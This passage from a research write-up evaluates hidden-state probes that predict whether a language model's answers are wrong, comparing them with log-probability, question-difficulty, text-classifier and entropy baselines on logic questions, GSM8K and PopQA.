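Many of the GSM8K labels were wrong as well. The model could write only 224 tokens, and solutions cut off at that limit counted as errors. On a new set of 600 problems, this procedure labeled 747 of 2,400 answers "wrong" although the model was right. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that the marking program could read were correct.

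Two other mistakes affected probes that compare pairs of candidate answers. Examples built from the same item appeared in both the training and test sets. The better candidate also came first in every test pair, and the probe had learned to favour that position.

The combined detector was also flawed. Kirin compressed the hidden states and the output signals together. Because there were 24,576 numbers from the hidden states and only a handful of output signals, the output signals received only about 0.01% of the weight. The combined detector was therefore almost the same as the probe alone, and its lead over the output signals did not properly measure how much the probe adds to them.

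### Predicting from the first 48 tokens

For the new version, Kirin fixed the rules before generating any data. The probe reads the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin chose 48 because it was the longest tested length at which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion. Kirin then used a set of text patterns to remove the answers that had already stated one.

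On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a classifier that used the average and lowest log-probability of the same 48 tokens. The difference is 0.243 (95% interval 0.129 to 0.365), although the test set contained only 45 wrong answers.

Proof depth and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. When Kirin added them to the log-probabilities and corrected the combined detector, the gain from hidden states fell to 0.073, and its interval included zero.

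Kirin had run that check after seeing the first result, and so fixed a plan before testing difficulty again on a second set of 1,164 questions. All of these questions had a proof depth of three or four, the two deepest levels. The baseline now included six facts about each question: its length, its proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct.

| Detector on the second set | AUROC |
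|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | 0.530 |
| Log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| Log-probabilities, question features and hidden states | 0.734 |

With the question features added, the baseline performs as well as the probe. Adding hidden states to this baseline raises its score by 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval includes zero depends on how the questions happen to be divided into folds, which the analysis did not fix. Kirin tried 31 divisions, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

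This result does not show that the probe detects only difficulty. Two detectors can have the same AUROC for different reasons, and the combination did slightly better than either one alone. The baseline also had access to the correct option, an advantage no real detector would have.

#### The right option in the hidden states

Kirin included the correct option because the hidden states contain information about it. On the first set of questions, another probe was used to predict which option each answer would end with. For 155 wrong answers, it predicted the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model later gave 17% of the time.

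Most of the training answers were right, so the probe may have learned to predict the correct option rather than the one the model would give. The result also suggests that, after 48 tokens, the hidden states contain more information about the question than about which option a particular answer will end in. When two answers to the same question ended in different options, the probe's predictions matched the answers' own options 54% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

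The hidden state at the end of the prompt also improved little on the question features, raising AUROC by 0.026 (interval −0.010 to 0.058). On this task, then, a probe that uses only the question adds little to a few simple measurements of difficulty. The first 48 tokens of the reasoning raised AUROC by another 0.049 over a baseline that included the end-of-prompt state (interval 0.008 to 0.089), so the start of the reasoning probably contains information that the question does not.

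### Two answers to one question

The second set also has 73 test pairs in which one answer to a question is right and another is wrong. The probe gave the right answer the better score in 74% of them, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The baseline did so in 52%, since its question features are the same for both answers and only the log-probabilities can differ. On the first set, the probe ranked 68% of 209 pairs correctly. These results are good evidence that the probe detects something besides how hard the question is.

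Kirin then looked at when each answer first stated its conclusion. The wrong answer did so earlier in 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. Kirin suggests that the model may reach some wrong answers too quickly. If so, the probe may be detecting the start of a short line of reasoning rather than a mistake in it. A rule that always chose the answer that stated its conclusion later would have been right in 78% of pairs, but it requires both answers to be finished, whereas the probe needs only the first 48 tokens.

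#### Classifiers that read the text

The information the probe uses could also be visible in the words the model writes. To test this, Kirin trained several classifiers on the text of the prompt and the same 48 tokens. One used the frequencies of words and short character sequences. The others were language models, DeBERTa-v3-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Kirin trained further for this task. The table gives the share of pairs that each detector ranked correctly:

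| Detector | 73 test pairs | All 237 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities and question features | 52% | 57% |
| Probe | 74% | 71–74% |
| Word and character frequencies | 75% | 76% |
| DeBERTa | 72% | 74% |
| Qwen | 62% | 64% |

The probe has two figures for all 237 pairs because Kirin trained it slightly differently for different comparisons. Only Qwen was clearly worse than the probe. A company that can see a model's reasoning could therefore do about as well here with a simple text classifier.

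The text classifiers were less reliable on the first set of questions. When ranking answers across questions, DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.770, about the same as the probe. Kirin then relabeled the answers by their first stated conclusion instead of their last, which changed 77 of 1,745 labels. DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's rose to 0.777. With so few wrong answers, changing a small number of labels can change the AUROC a lot.

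The probe's advantage within questions may not extend beyond this task and model. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly (interval 45% to 61%). On the logic questions with Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a closely related model, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly (interval 46% to 67%). Neither result is distinguishable from chance. The weights of Ouro-RLTT are not public, so other researchers cannot repeat the main experiment from the start.

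A probe that reads more of the answer may do better. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that the hidden states of right and wrong solutions look alike in the early steps of reasoning and separate in the later ones.

### Choosing among 30 answers

Orgad and colleagues' experiment with 30 sampled answers, mentioned in the first section, also holds the question fixed. Their probe reads the exact answer tokens, so it has access to the complete answer. They trained it on one answer per question, then used it to choose among the 30 samples on TriviaQA, Winobias and arithmetic problems. They compared its choices with the greedy answer, a random choice and a majority vote.

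Choosing with the probe raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on all three datasets, but the gain depended on how the samples were distributed. Orgad and colleagues sorted the questions into five types. They also trained probes to recognise each type from the hidden states of the greedy answer. The last column gives the range of AUROCs on TriviaQA across their four models:

| Type | The 30 samples | AUROC |
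|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | At least half are refusals | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | At least half are right | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | At least half give the same wrong answer | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer appear about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

On questions the model usually got right, the probe hardly improved accuracy, because the greedy answer was usually correct already. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in other groups, including questions with two competing answers and questions where the model mostly repeated the same mistake but sometimes answered correctly. The paper's text also lists among these groups one where the model gave many different answers, none of them right. This must be an error, because no method could choose a right answer from those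 samples.

The size of these gains depends on the baseline. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 20 of 30 samples and the right one in six, a majority vote picks the wrong answer, and a random choice among the samples is right 20% of the time. A probe that picked the right answer on half of such questions would gain 50 percentage points over the vote but only 30 over the random choice.

The experiment also did not include a selector based on output signals other than the vote. Kirin included one in a smaller test with four finished answers per question. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, a probe chose a right answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector using only length and format chose a right answer 35 times, mostly by avoiding answers that the marking program could not read. In another test, where every answer was readable, the probe was right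 on 27 of 32 questions and the length-and-format selector on 24. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Orgad and colleagues' results still show that a correctness probe can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which the imaginary difficulty detector cannot do, but they do not show that the probe does this better than a simpler method such as P(True).

#### Why repeated mistakes are hard to recognise

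The AUROCs in the table above measure how well a probe separates one type of question from all the others, not right answers from wrong ones. The 0.59 for consistently incorrect answers is therefore not a correctness probe's AUROC on those answers.

The probes easily recognised questions that drew many different answers and questions that the model usually got right. They struggled with questions that drew two competing answers and questions on which the model repeated the same mistake. We would expect this pattern if hidden states mostly reflected how much a model's answers vary. Questions with two competing answers would lie in the middle of that scale, where a linear probe cannot single them out, and a repeated mistake would look much like a repeated right answer.

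### A probe and the entropy of the first token

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares a question-only probe with a simple uncertainty score, using 4,000 PopQA questions. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B each answered every question once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at temperature 0.7. The models were allowed to answer "I don't know".

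The label for each question records whether at least one of the six answers is correct, not whether the greedy answer is. A question with a wrong greedy answer and one correct sample therefore gets the same label as a question the model always answers correctly. Abstentions count as not correct, so six replies of "I don't know" get the same label as six wrong answers.

The probe reads the last token of the prompt. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Both can be computed before the model writes any of its answer.

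Sadeghi and Becker also sorted the wrong greedy answers by how stable they were. If none of the six answers was correct, they called the error uncertain when at most two of the five samples repeated the greedy answer, and confident when at least four did. The table compares the two detectors on four tasks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| All questions: no correct answer or at least one | Probe leads by 0.15 on LLaMA and 0.11 on Gemma; equal on Qwen |
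| Wrong greedy answers only: same labels | Probe leads by 0.13 on LLaMA and 0.17 on Gemma; no lead on Qwen |
| Wrong greedy answers and abstentions: same labels | Probe leads by 0.09 to 0.37 on all three models |
| Uncertain or confident errors | Entropy 0.69–0.87, probe 0.59–0.71 |

The equal result for Qwen on all questions is uncertain because it depends on a probe AUROC of 0.877, while another table gives 0.945 for what appears to be the same comparison. Qwen sometimes produced no answer, and those questions may have been counted differently in the two tables.

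#### What the probe's lead means

Abstentions explain much of the probe's success. The models declined to answer 57% to 78% of the questions. In the class of questions with no correct answer among the six answers, 68% to 92% had an abstention, depending on the model. The probe therefore learned mainly to separate questions the model would decline from questions it could answer. This helps predict an abstention, but a system can detect one more easily by reading the reply.

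First-token entropy is poorly suited to this task. A model that is sure to decline may give a high probability to the first word of "I don't know", so its entropy would be as low as for a well-known fact. This probably explains why entropy was close to or below chance on LLaMA and Gemma in the task that added abstentions to the wrong answers.

The comparison among wrong answers alone is closer to ordinary error detection, but it is much weaker. The AUROCs were only 0.61 to 0.64, and the models made just 71, 33 and 35 errors for which another sample was right. Five samples are also too few to group every error correctly. If the right answer has a 5% probability, all five samples miss it 77% of the time.

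Entropy's lead on the last task is also unsurprising, because both entropy and whether a model repeats an answer depend directly on the model's output probabilities. Sadeghi and Becker had trained the probe on a different distinction. A probe trained to separate confident from uncertain errors might do better, although Orgad and colleagues' probes for consistently incorrect answers suggest that the task would still be hard. Combining the probe with entropy did not improve on entropy alone for this task.

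### Which errors each signal misses

Confident errors are common. Sadeghi and Becker counted 259 confident and 180 uncertain errors for LLaMA, and 576 confident and 328 uncertain errors for Gemma. Only Qwen had more uncertain errors (123) than confident ones (83).

First-token entropy misses most confident errors. At a threshold that flagged about 10% of correctly answered questions, it flagged 63% to 88% of uncertain errors but only 22% to 41% of confident ones. The probe also flagged a larger share of uncertain errors than of confident ones, by 21 to 32 percentage points. That gap is smaller than entropy's in all three models, which could mean that the probe catches more confident errors or fewer uncertain ones.

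When every sampled answer contains the same mistake, a probe can provide information that agreement scores lack. Kirin looked at 1,855 answers to logic questions that matched every other readable answer to the same question. Only 36 were wrong, and agreement could not separate these from the rest. The probe had an AUROC of 0.69 (interval 0.60 to 0.77) on these answers and 0.59 on GSM8K. Some of this performance could again come from question difficulty, because the answers belong to different questions.

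The 0.69 is close to what Cheang and colleagues found for errors that rely on a strong association with the subject, where token probability was no better than chance. In both cases, the probe catches some, but far from all, of the errors that uncertainty scores miss. Such cases may also be too rare to affect a system's overall performance. When Kirin added the 48-token probe to a baseline that combined agreement, length, token probabilities, entropy and question features, decisions about which answers to withhold did not measurably improve.

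Like semantic entropy, a probe that reads only the question can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, the one wrong answer gets the same low risk score as the nine right ones. Self-consistency would easily flag the wrong answer, and a probe at the exact answer tokens at least has the information to do so.

A second model may help detect confident errors more than another signal from the first model would. Gemma was also confidently wrong on about half of the questions that LLaMA got confidently wrong, and Qwen was on 17%. On the rest, the second model gave at least one correct answer among its six, declined to answer, or repeated its own wrong answer less consistently. Comparing the two models' answers could therefore expose some errors that one model's hidden states and samples don't reveal.
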